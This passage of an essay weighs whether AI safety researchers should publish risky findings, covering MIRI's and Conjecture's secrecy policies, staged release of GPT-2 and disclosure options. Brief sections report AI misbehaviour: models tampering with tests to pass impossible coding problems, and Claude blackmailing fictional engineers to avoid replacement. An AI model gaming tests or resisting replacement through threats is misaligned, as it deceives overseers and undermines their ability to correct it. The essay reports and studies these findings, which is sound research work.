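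Chan's reply was reasonable, but later developments have weakened it. One of H3's main designers later co-created Mamba, which builds on H3, and companies including Nvidia have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites both H3 and the induction heads research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* goes further and credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, though it counts informal analysis as interpretability. None of this shows how much later these designs would have appeared if Anthropic had kept its findings private.

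H3 had already worried people on Twitter, which led Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to write a post in early 2023 about whether to publish interpretability research. They concluded that the decision depends on the result. A basic insight into how networks work could change how companies design them. A method for detecting a concept inside a model is less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. They suggested showing the riskiest results to a few trusted people first.

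They also saw reason to expect more trouble as interpretability tools improved. Interpretability had so far done little for capabilities or alignment, perhaps because the tools were still too weak to help with either. One researcher they consulted thought understanding models well enough to align them would probably also bring massive capability gains. Another, Neel Nanda, wanted to publish nearly everything because secrecy would make it harder to build a large field. He also thought newcomers worried far too much about the harm their first project could do.

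A commenter on the H3 post suggested studying narrower questions, such as how a model represents its values, instead of trying to understand everything about the model. This seems a good choice for an independent researcher who wants to publish without much worry, as long as people already know to look for the problems that matter for alignment.

### Publishing what models can do

Some safety researchers measure what existing AI systems can do instead of developing methods. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that they should publish these measurements, especially tests of agents, which are language models that take many steps to complete a task. He favored publishing the results even if they revealed small improvements in how to build an agent.

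Christiano's main reason for publishing tests of what AI can do is that people who underestimate AI will prepare badly for it. A company may protect a model poorly if it doesn't realise what a thief could do with it, and governments react largely to what AI systems can visibly do. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published tests mostly inform everybody else. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of publishing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

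For agents, he thought the harm might be close to zero, because he expected faster progress now to lead to slower progress later. He estimated that each day of speedup now would cause half a day of slowdown later. He also thought that a day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because safety researchers can then study the systems that matter most. The half-day gained later would therefore make up for the day lost now.

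Christiano also expected agents to be fairly safe because they would work in steps that people could read and check. One critic agreed that sharing information was probably good but expected companies to train agents on the final outcome of a task, which gives the agents less reason to work in a way people can follow. The critic seems to have been closer to right. Christiano had thought agents might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their rewards, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a set of impossible coding problems on which many models cheat by tampering with the tests. This makes faster progress on agents look more harmful than Christiano thought, though it also makes accurate information about them more valuable.

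Before Open Philanthropy invited proposals for measuring language models' abilities, a grantmaker there asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether funding this work would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, 25 of them positively. Asking them was a sensible precaution against the unilateralist's curse, although the grantmaker chose whom to ask. In a later call for proposals, Open Philanthropy pointed out that companies' promises to act when AI reaches a certain level of ability depend on accurate tests. Independent researchers who do this work have an easier time than most, because funders want the results to be public.

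### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

A benchmark score is one of the clearest results a researcher can show a funder, but a high score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model, which captured 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

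In the table, 100% means the two orders are identical and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
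| Treating different groups of people equally in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They suggest that grants encourage this too, because researchers can describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to funders. This is plausible, but they give no figures on how often researchers do it.

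The study doesn't show that safety research has sped up AI. It compares different models, whereas a researcher usually wants to know whether a method makes a particular model safer. A test of misconceptions could answer that question if the researcher changes nothing else about the model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding everything else constant once a benchmark becomes popular. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and it leaves out interpretability.

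Funders can use benchmark results to help decide where to give grants. If larger models already do better on a safety benchmark without work aimed at improving their scores, companies will probably make progress on it anyway, and a grant would do more good elsewhere. Some later studies measure capability and safety together. In experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to correct specific alignment failures, and their methods raised safety scores without reducing capability.

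### Alignment research as training data

Companies train language models on a large part of the public internet, including papers and forum posts about how AI might deceive people, so alignment writing could make models behave worse. In the early 2025 experiments described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave an existing model extra training on documents about cheating, so the effect of ordinary internet text remained unclear.

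In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model says an AI should act. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained one on ordinary internet text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial stories, papers and news articles to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. All four models then answered two sets of questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good and a bad action. The artificial documents covered the situations in only one of the sets.

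| What the model read | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models less aligned. But the filter removed 9% of the documents, including some about fictional evil robots, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from alignment research. Adding more documents about misaligned AI had a small effect in the situations they described and none in others. Each version of the model took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

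The differences shrank but did not disappear when Tice and colleagues trained the models further to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on only ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Strangely, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on only ordinary text.

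OpenAI tried some of the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. After the model's initial training, OpenAI trained it on 230,000 documents about either good or bad AI behaviour, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, documents about good behaviour still helped and those about bad behaviour still hurt, but both effects were smaller. In tests based on more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects overall. In tests where the model acted as an agent, average results were about the same with either kind of document or with no extra documents.

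The study's result is fairly reassuring for people who write about misaligned AI, because companies train their models in much the same way. But OpenAI added the documents late and used only one kind, so a different mixture might have had a lasting effect. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the study, still thought the general approach was promising.

Anthropic takes the worry more seriously. In 2025 tests, its model Claude sometimes tried to blackmail fictional engineers who planned to replace it. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, some earlier models chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never do so in testing. Anthropic's *Teaching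 Claude why* reports that stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour. The improvement shows that training can remove the behaviour, but it doesn't prove what caused it.

In a 2025 paper quoted by *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported signs in some tests that earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour. They named two prominent studies that Anthropic staff had helped write. An obscure forum post would presumably have much less influence.

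The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and has faced the criticism that the story could come true because models learn from it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the project replies that later training matters more than internet text and that one more story adds very little to that text. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first is less certain. As one reader pointed out, a model might fall back on what it learned from the internet in a situation its later training didn't cover.

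If the problem turns out to be serious, developers can leave the texts out of their training data. Authors can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they choose that data. The string is free to add and people can still read the work, but it doesn't help if a company ignores it or if a summary or quotation omits it. Developers can also filter by topic without authors' help, as Tice and colleagues did. They found that adding good examples worked better than filtering alone, but still saw a case for removing detailed accounts of how people monitor AI systems. A canary string is a reasonable precaution for independent researchers who publish such accounts, but it is probably unnecessary for most other posts.

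### How much one independent researcher adds

The best-documented cases began with people who had far more resources than an independent researcher. OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, Anthropic published the research on induction heads, and a university team used that research to design the H3 architecture. This pattern may partly reflect missing citations, since a company engineer who gets an idea from a forum post might never cite it. But a company can also test and use its own ideas immediately, while an outsider has to persuade someone else to try them.

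Suppose that a typical independent paper speeds up AI a hundredth as much as Christiano thinks he did in those years at OpenAI. If his "a few days" means three, the paper brings dangerous AI 43 minutes closer. In the earlier example of the publication test, losing a day with two years left raised the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million, so losing 43 minutes would raise it by about 0.3 in a million. That is far less than the benefit of 5 in a million that the example assumed if alignment is hard.

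On Habryka's view of RLHF, a hundredth of four to eight weeks is 7 to 13 hours, and the harm would be about 3 to 6 in a million. The same ordinary paper would then be close to the point where publishing does as much harm as good. The hundredth is made up, but the example shows that two people can disagree about a small paper because they disagree about what happened with ChatGPT.

Companies may also come to need outside ideas less. In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents' best method for correcting an alignment failure outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents had clear scores to improve, which researchers working on basic theory usually lack. An outside researcher who publishes another such method will probably do little to speed up AI, but may also do little for safety.

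A few independent researchers could still have a large effect, because a few findings change far more than the rest. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that this makes experience a poor guide. Someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned very little about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

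## Groups that kept their alignment research private

Researchers who can't tell in advance which results will be dangerous can keep everything private at first and decide later what to release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied alignment long before the large AI companies did, adopted this approach in 2018. Conjecture, an alignment company, wrote more detailed rules in 2022.

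### MIRI's policy

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then the executive director, announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

The policy mainly protected research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the network's score. The trained network may work well, but even its developers struggle to understand how. MIRI was looking for a method that would be just as general but easy to understand and align from the start, and was writing software to test its ideas.

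Soares called the broader goal deconfusion, which means learning to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that he could learn by age 20.

Soares's main safety worry was that clear concepts might also help people build more capable AI. He would happily publish an alignment result like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it helped researchers invent systems that can. A result like that could speed up AI many years later, and he thought it was very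 hard to predict what an insight would lead to.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up research. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy also saved them the time of explaining half-finished ideas to people who would get little from them. Soares compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could skip because James Clerk Maxwell would later turn them into a few equations.

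If other researchers had little use for MIRI's early ideas, publishing them would probably not have sped up AI much in the short term. Soares replied that the harm might come five or ten years after the insight. This is possible, but it would be a reason to hide almost any basic research. Soares also acknowledged that the worry matters less if advanced AI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how companies build it.

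In its announcement, MIRI named no committee and gave no criteria for choosing what to release. It said that it might share a finding with the public or only with another closed safety group, and that delays might be very long. Even before the announcement, its staff had tried to make sure that a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements wasn't dangerous before publishing it, although the method had no practical use.

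Soares acknowledged that keeping research private would have drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from outsiders, give less help to researchers elsewhere, and find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money, and following the rules would take time and strain relationships. He expected most of these drawbacks to be substantial but thought privacy would still make research go significantly faster.

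MIRI tried to limit the damage secrecy did to its hiring by meeting candidates in person. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes working on secret research while interviewing engineers and teaching at workshops for technical people interested in AI risk. This probably helped, but a workshop reaches far fewer people than a paper.

### How the research turned out

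In December 2020, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others started something new.

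We can't tell how much secrecy contributed to the project's failure. Attempts to replace a field's standard method usually fail, and nobody ran an open version of the project for comparison. But Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up the research, and one of his reasons for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly. That is at least weak evidence against his prediction.

Secrecy also makes it harder for others to learn from the failure. MIRI has described the approach only in general terms, so someone with a similar idea today can't check where it went wrong.

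MIRI still did some of its research publicly. In the same update, it listed public work on the theory of agents and on reasoning about a world too complex to model fully, but warned that this work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Outsiders therefore could not reliably judge MIRI's research by its papers.

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI's strength was research, not outreach. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The next month MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy, and soon afterwards it closed its agent foundations team.

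Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year after it came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported that a member of Congress had held it up in the chamber. The failure of the secret research probably contributed to this change of direction, but it wasn't the only cause, since MIRI was just as gloomy about most of the alignment research others had published.

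### What former staff say about secrecy

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes secrecy at MIRI before the policy became public. Jessica Taylor wrote it about her time at MIRI, where she worked from 2015 to 2017, and at CFAR, a related organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. She says MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because answering might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that discussing it could make AI come sooner. She adds that the rules made it hard to discuss the rules themselves.

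Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and was hospitalized. She had used psychedelic drugs, but she also links her state of mind to spending more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had left out the main causes, which he thought were drugs and a social circle that encouraged paranoia about MIRI. He said he lacked hard evidence for some of this. Taylor responded to him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021).

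Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misconstrued some conversations. He did not mention the rule against asking about projects. Outsiders can't establish what caused one person's illness, and Taylor says she isn't sad that she chose MIRI over Google or a university. The rule is easier to assess, since under it two colleagues stuck on the same problem would find out only if an executive noticed.

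Thomas Kwa joined a small MIRI team in September 2022. Soares mentored the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa says that Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. The team could share its own ideas as it saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share his.

The project's purpose was for team members to learn to think like Soares, so they often couldn't separate their ideas from his. Before sharing anything, they needed a long conversation about who had come up with which insight. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. When they eventually talked to Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

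Kwa concludes that the team was too cautious. He also blames its inexperience, a lack of concrete problems and difficulty communicating with Soares. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and valued the mentoring highly, but agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He thought the communication problems had roughly halved the project's speed.

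In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Soares gave a different account of the rules. He said he had made the agreement with Vivek Hebbar, one of the team's first members, and that the others answered to Hebbar and his judgement on secrecy, not to Soares. He said he had tried to explain this to the whole team but might not have succeeded. Kwa may therefore have spent a year following a stricter rule than Soares intended. Such misunderstandings are likely when people agree on secrecy in conversation, and a page of written rules would probably have prevented this one.

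Kwa suggests that a team like his could work in public until it starts getting impressive results, then go private. One reader objected that the early work might already give away the important information. Kwa replied that machine learning researchers don't act on everything they could deduce, and that it matters more to hold back the first paper with impressive results. This seems right for most projects, but going private late would help less when the main danger is the idea itself.

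Kwa and one of the people questioning him had also heard complaints from earlier MIRI employees. Some had to build one part of a system without knowing what the whole was for, which made it hard to choose between designs.

Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI's agent foundations team closed, and he left feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He found it hard to see how such work could do any good. People at MIRI assumed that something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he never learned what. He also thinks secrecy slowed research significantly by removing feedback, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagreed. He still believes some research should be secret, roughly the kind that would create dangerous capabilities, but he planned to write more publicly and hold some of his research calls in the open.

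People who were unhappy are more likely to write about it, and those who still have confidential work to protect can say less in reply. Nevertheless, Kwa and Demski both found that privacy kept out criticism that would have helped people see when to stop. Soares had expected privacy to free people's thinking, and perhaps it did that too.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. That July it published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities, not embarrassing facts or business secrets. Conjecture did not want to share everything with everyone, because a secret is much harder to keep among 30 people than among five, so it assigned each project one of three levels of secrecy.

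| Level | Who may know | How to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as Conjecture and one other lab | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | No further step, and no reliable way to take it back |

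At Conjecture, any project that could conceivably help AI capabilities should start as secret. An employee with an idea for training models faster, for example, can ask the coordinator to make the project secret, and the coordinator must normally agree. The two of them write down who knows about the project and whether members may share particular facts about it with anyone else. Members mostly discuss the project aloud and avoid writing about it.

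If the employee later wants a colleague's opinion, they first ask the project leader and then give everyone on the list a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also refuse when everyone agrees, but is supposed to do so only because of private information about the colleague.

Conjecture's policy can prevent employees from mentioning even published methods. If the company started using a published trick for faster training, employees could not tell outsiders, because the company's interest might draw attention to the trick. But employees who are asked directly should be honest that they follow a policy of keeping some things secret, and explain why.

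Conjecture's coordinator was Connor Leahy, one of its founders. He knew about every secret and private project, so that at least one person could see everything the company was doing. He also judged whether a leak was deliberate, and if it was, Conjecture would dismiss the person responsible. If Leahy himself was under suspicion, a named deputy would take over. This gave one person a great deal of power, but employees always knew whom to ask, which would have helped Kwa's team.

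Conjecture planned to ask people outside the company before making private work public. It was considering Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, though none had yet confirmed. Outside approval is a good safeguard against a company convincing itself to publish something profitable. But every project member also had a veto, which could keep useful work private.

When the policy appeared, one reader said that it explains how to handle dangerous information but, beyond five examples, hardly explains how to recognise it. Another predicted that a busy coordinator would delay projects, because a team would wait weeks for permission to consult someone who could have saved it months. This reader wanted the coordinator to commit to answering very quickly.

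Someone also asked for a report after six months on how Conjecture's information hazard policy was working, but the company seems never to have published one. Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) lists publishing the policy among the company's early activities. A later, undated version, *Information Hazard Policy*, names deputies by job title instead of first name, which suggests that the company kept the policy long enough to need to update it. Outsiders can't tell from these documents how many projects were secret, whether anything leaked, or whether the rules slowed people down.

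In March 2026, Leahy became the American director of ControlAI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, according to gcoleman86's post *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*. The post is a weak source, but if it is right, the leaders of both MIRI and Conjecture went from keeping technical research private to warning the public.

### Anthropic's case-by-case review

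Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It decides on each release separately, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. It has described this process in much less detail than Conjecture described its own.

The difference matters most for an ordinary result that nobody feels strongly about, which one organisation might publish and another keep private. MIRI would keep it private, because it required a positive reason to release a result. Conjecture could make it public from the start, unless it might help capabilities, in which case several people would have to agree to release it. Anthropic would weigh the benefits and risks without presuming that the result should stay private.

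Anthropic reviews its alignment research case by case, which has let it publish a great deal of that research and get criticism of it. It also published its work on induction heads, which later helped other researchers design a more efficient kind of language model. The work helped safety researchers understand language models too, and Anthropic could not have known how others would use it, so publishing it doesn't show that the review was careless. But outsiders don't know how many papers Anthropic has held back, or whether a commercial interest ever influenced a decision that it made on safety grounds.

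### Visible costs and invisible benefits

Outsiders can see some of the drawbacks of secrecy. Kwa got important criticism late, and MIRI expected to lose potential recruits and donors. Secrecy also hurts credibility. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended working at most other safety organisations instead of Conjecture, complaining that its research was low-quality and that it engaged too little with other researchers. They may have judged it unfairly because they couldn't see all its work, but a company can't easily answer such criticism while keeping its best work secret.

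The benefits are much harder to see, because the public record can't show whether MIRI's secret research contained anything useful. Withholding an idea that would have brought dangerous AI a month closer would probably have been worth all the policy's costs, but the research may have contained nothing useful to anyone, in which case the policy protected nothing.

The second possibility seems more likely. The project failed by MIRI's own standards, and companies have built increasingly powerful AI using gradient descent, the method it was meant to replace. Kwa similarly argues that his own team's secrets were probably not very dangerous because the team was stuck. However, a method can fail to make AI safe and still make it more capable, and MIRI had to decide whether to keep its research private before it knew how the work would turn out. One commenter argued that an organisation may be too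 late if it waits until it has a dangerous secret before writing its rules.

MIRI could provide better evidence on whether secrecy was justified by showing its notes from 2017 to 2020 to a few outside experts, who could judge whether the ideas would have helped AI companies at the time. If most turned out to be harmless, researchers with similar ideas could worry less about publishing them. Finding a few clearly dangerous ideas would give the case for secrecy an example, which it now lacks.

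### Why secrecy is harder for a lone researcher

MIRI said it had not adopted its policy of keeping research private years earlier because of the drawbacks. Secrecy began to seem workable once money was less scarce. In 2020, the year its main project failed, MIRI received about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and decided it didn't need a formal winter fundraiser.

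At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves (MIRI 2024). In reply to a reader of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it was asking for money only from donors who didn't need MIRI to justify every step. A researcher who lives on $4,500 a month would need $108,000 in savings to go two years without income, and few people on short grants have close to that much.

MIRI's researchers also had colleagues to talk to. Even under strict rules, Kwa could discuss his work with teammates every day and with Soares every few weeks. A Conjecture employee with a dangerous result could consult a coordinator, and would still get paid if the result went unpublished. An independent researcher who shows their work to nobody has no one to find mistakes, help decide whether to publish, or later vouch that the work exists.

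Lone researchers have some advantages. They can't accidentally leak a colleague's idea, and they never have to work out whose insight a result depends on. They can also get the freedom that MIRI's researchers found in working privately, with little difficulty, by promising themselves not to decide about publication until a project is finished. But they are at a disadvantage if their grant ends and they have only private work to show.

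Demski was in a better position when he lost his job, because MIRI had let him publish some of his research. Readers were signing up to pay him monthly within days of his asking for support, and one explained that they had learned a great deal from his writing.

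## Partial disclosure and who decides

A researcher with a risky result can share part of it, share it late, or share it with only a few people. Any of these might give a funder something to judge without giving AI companies the whole finding.

| Option | What the researcher releases | To whom | When | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private circulation | Usually the full draft | A few trusted readers | Before deciding whether to publish | A reader talks |
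| Delay | Everything | Everyone | After a chosen date or event | Someone else publishes first |
| Findings without code or method | The claim and some evidence | Everyone | Immediately | Readers work out the missing part, or can't check the claim |
| Staged release | Weaker versions, then the full one | Everyone, sometimes with early access for partners | Over several months | Other groups build the full version meanwhile |
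| Advance notice | Details of a flaw | Affected developers, then everyone | Shortly before publication | The developers are the people who shouldn't have it |

### Trusted readers and quiet publication

Private circulation is the easiest option for independent researchers because they don't need anyone's permission. Readers can find mistakes, and consulting them makes it less likely that the most optimistic person who knows a result will decide alone whether to publish it.

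Sharing drafts with carefully chosen readers can still start rumours, as happened with Anthropic's cryptography papers of November 2026. Anthropic sent drafts of the papers, which concerned lattice cryptography that should protect data against future quantum computers, to outside cryptographers and the US government. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), other researchers heard about the main result after a workshop in mid-November, and three early readers described it to NPR anonymously before publication. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) adds that an Anthropic engineer added to the speculation by linking to a new review group's website, and that some experts blamed the lack of information for panic in boardrooms.

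The attack turned out to need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). An independent researcher's draft would attract much less attention, but its readers may still talk if the result is surprising enough.

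Researchers can also publish openly but quietly. A commenter on Vanessa Kosoy's *Needed* (2020), a forum post asking alignment researchers to agree on a policy for risky results, suggested that so many AI papers appear each year that a plain one, perhaps under a pseudonym, would reach interested colleagues and few others. Another commenter warned that software for comparing writing styles might later reveal the author, which would draw more attention to the paper than an ordinary release.

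Visible efforts to hide something can also confirm that it matters. The same discussion gives the example of the US Department of Energy, which tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb. The writer had taken most of the ideas from accessible sources, including an encyclopedia, and the attempt to censor the article persuaded people that it was at least partly right.

### Delay and missing parts

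The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, lists several ways to delay publication. A researcher can wait until defences exist, until another group is about to publish the same thing, or until a date announced in advance. They can also announce only when they will reconsider, which is safer if the result may look worse in a year but gives other people less to rely on.

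A researcher who delays publishing a paper can protect their credit for it by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. A match proves that the paper existed when the hash was published, but a funder can't judge the paper's quality from the hash.

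The Partnership on AI also suggests that researchers submit papers to a journal or conference as usual, ask it to postpone publication if reviewers accept the work, and keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show employers. This idea would help more with funding, since a grantmaker could presumably read the same log. But the journal has to agree to the delay, and many independent researchers avoid journals because they are slow.

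Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers always publish everything someone would need to run their systems. Some parts are also riskier to publish than others. For example, code that trains a model on hundreds of chips is more useful to a careless developer than code that trains one on a single chip.

Machine learning researchers seem to object to some omissions much more than others. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that 84% of those they surveyed in 2019 thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, while only 22% said this about the trained model. This is a problem for alignment researchers, since the general idea is often the part they worry about sharing. A researcher may also misjudge which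 parts are safe to publish. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a student who reconstructs a withheld system from the pieces its makers thought harmless.

### Staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, citing the risk of malicious use. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staggered the releases to allow time to study risks and benefits between them.

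Four research organisations partnered with OpenAI to study the unreleased full GPT-2 model, and OpenAI published a legal agreement that other groups could use for similar partnerships. One partner showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next version and 6.91 for the full model. Staged release was intended to let evidence from one stage inform the next, and OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more willing to release the full model.

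But OpenAI could not control what others built in the meantime. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, partly to give the field a complete test case. Some developers cooperated, including Hugging Face, which chose not to release the large version.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics had called the delayed release futile or a publicity stunt, and the result is consistent with their view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. It is also consistent with the delay having helped a little, since nobody knows what an immediate release would have done.

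Independent researchers will rarely be able to copy this approach, because a theoretical insight, unlike a language model, usually has no smaller version to release. Someone with an experimental method could publish results on small models and hold back the tests on larger ones, but a company that reads the published results can run the larger tests itself.

### Warning developers first

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public. AI companies and other organisations have set up similar channels, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers didn't know about them. Of the 12 reporting systems it compared, only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Someone who finds a way around several companies' safeguards may therefore have to report it to each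 company separately.

Longpre and colleagues built a form for sending one report to several companies and public databases. It has six required questions and allows anonymity, which should help independent researchers who have no legal department. The form suits flaws that a company can fix.

Advance notice works badly when no company can fix the weakness, as the Partnership on AI notes about realistic fake videos. It is harmful when the researcher fears that developers will use the results to build more powerful AI. Kosoy said explicitly that results should be withheld from the broader AI community rather than the general public.

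### Who should make the decision

Whittlestone and Ovadya break the problem of publication norms into five questions: what the options for releasing research are, when researchers should use each one, what process should govern the choice, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for all this. Researchers working alone can answer the first question, but they will struggle with those about process and money.

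Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement over openness to three questions: whether misuse is worse than leaving AI in the hands of a few rich groups, whether holding back a result achieves anything if others will soon find it, and whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon. If such systems are coming, it makes sense to practise handling disclosure before the stakes rise. AI has advanced so much since 2019 that this argument looks right in hindsight, but the other two disagreements remain.

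Kosoy argued that individuals should not each have to invent a disclosure policy, because deciding well requires both technical knowledge and an understanding of how scientific progress happens, and few people have both. Some organisations probably had policies, but as far as Kosoy knew they neither shared nor coordinated them, so individually sensible choices could still have bad results together. Kosoy wanted alignment researchers to debate which results to publish, where to ask for advice, and what to do with a result that should stay private. Kosoy expected them to publish most results until one group could plausibly build safe advanced AI by itself, which would strengthen the case for secrecy.

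One commenter doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive policy in advance, because new insights are by definition unexpected. Kosoy replied that researchers could at least use a rule of thumb, treating a result with more caution the more it supplied of what AI still lacked, the easier it was to put into practice, and the more surprising it was. Kosoy admitted that a list of what AI still lacks might be dangerous to publish.

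Another commenter, who had been deciding case by case, suggested a page of resources with a list of trusted people willing to give confidential advice. This seems the best idea in the discussion, because it would take little to set up and would not require the field to agree on rules first. Four years later, Leake still knew of no established place to share risky ideas privately.

### Review before publication

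Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

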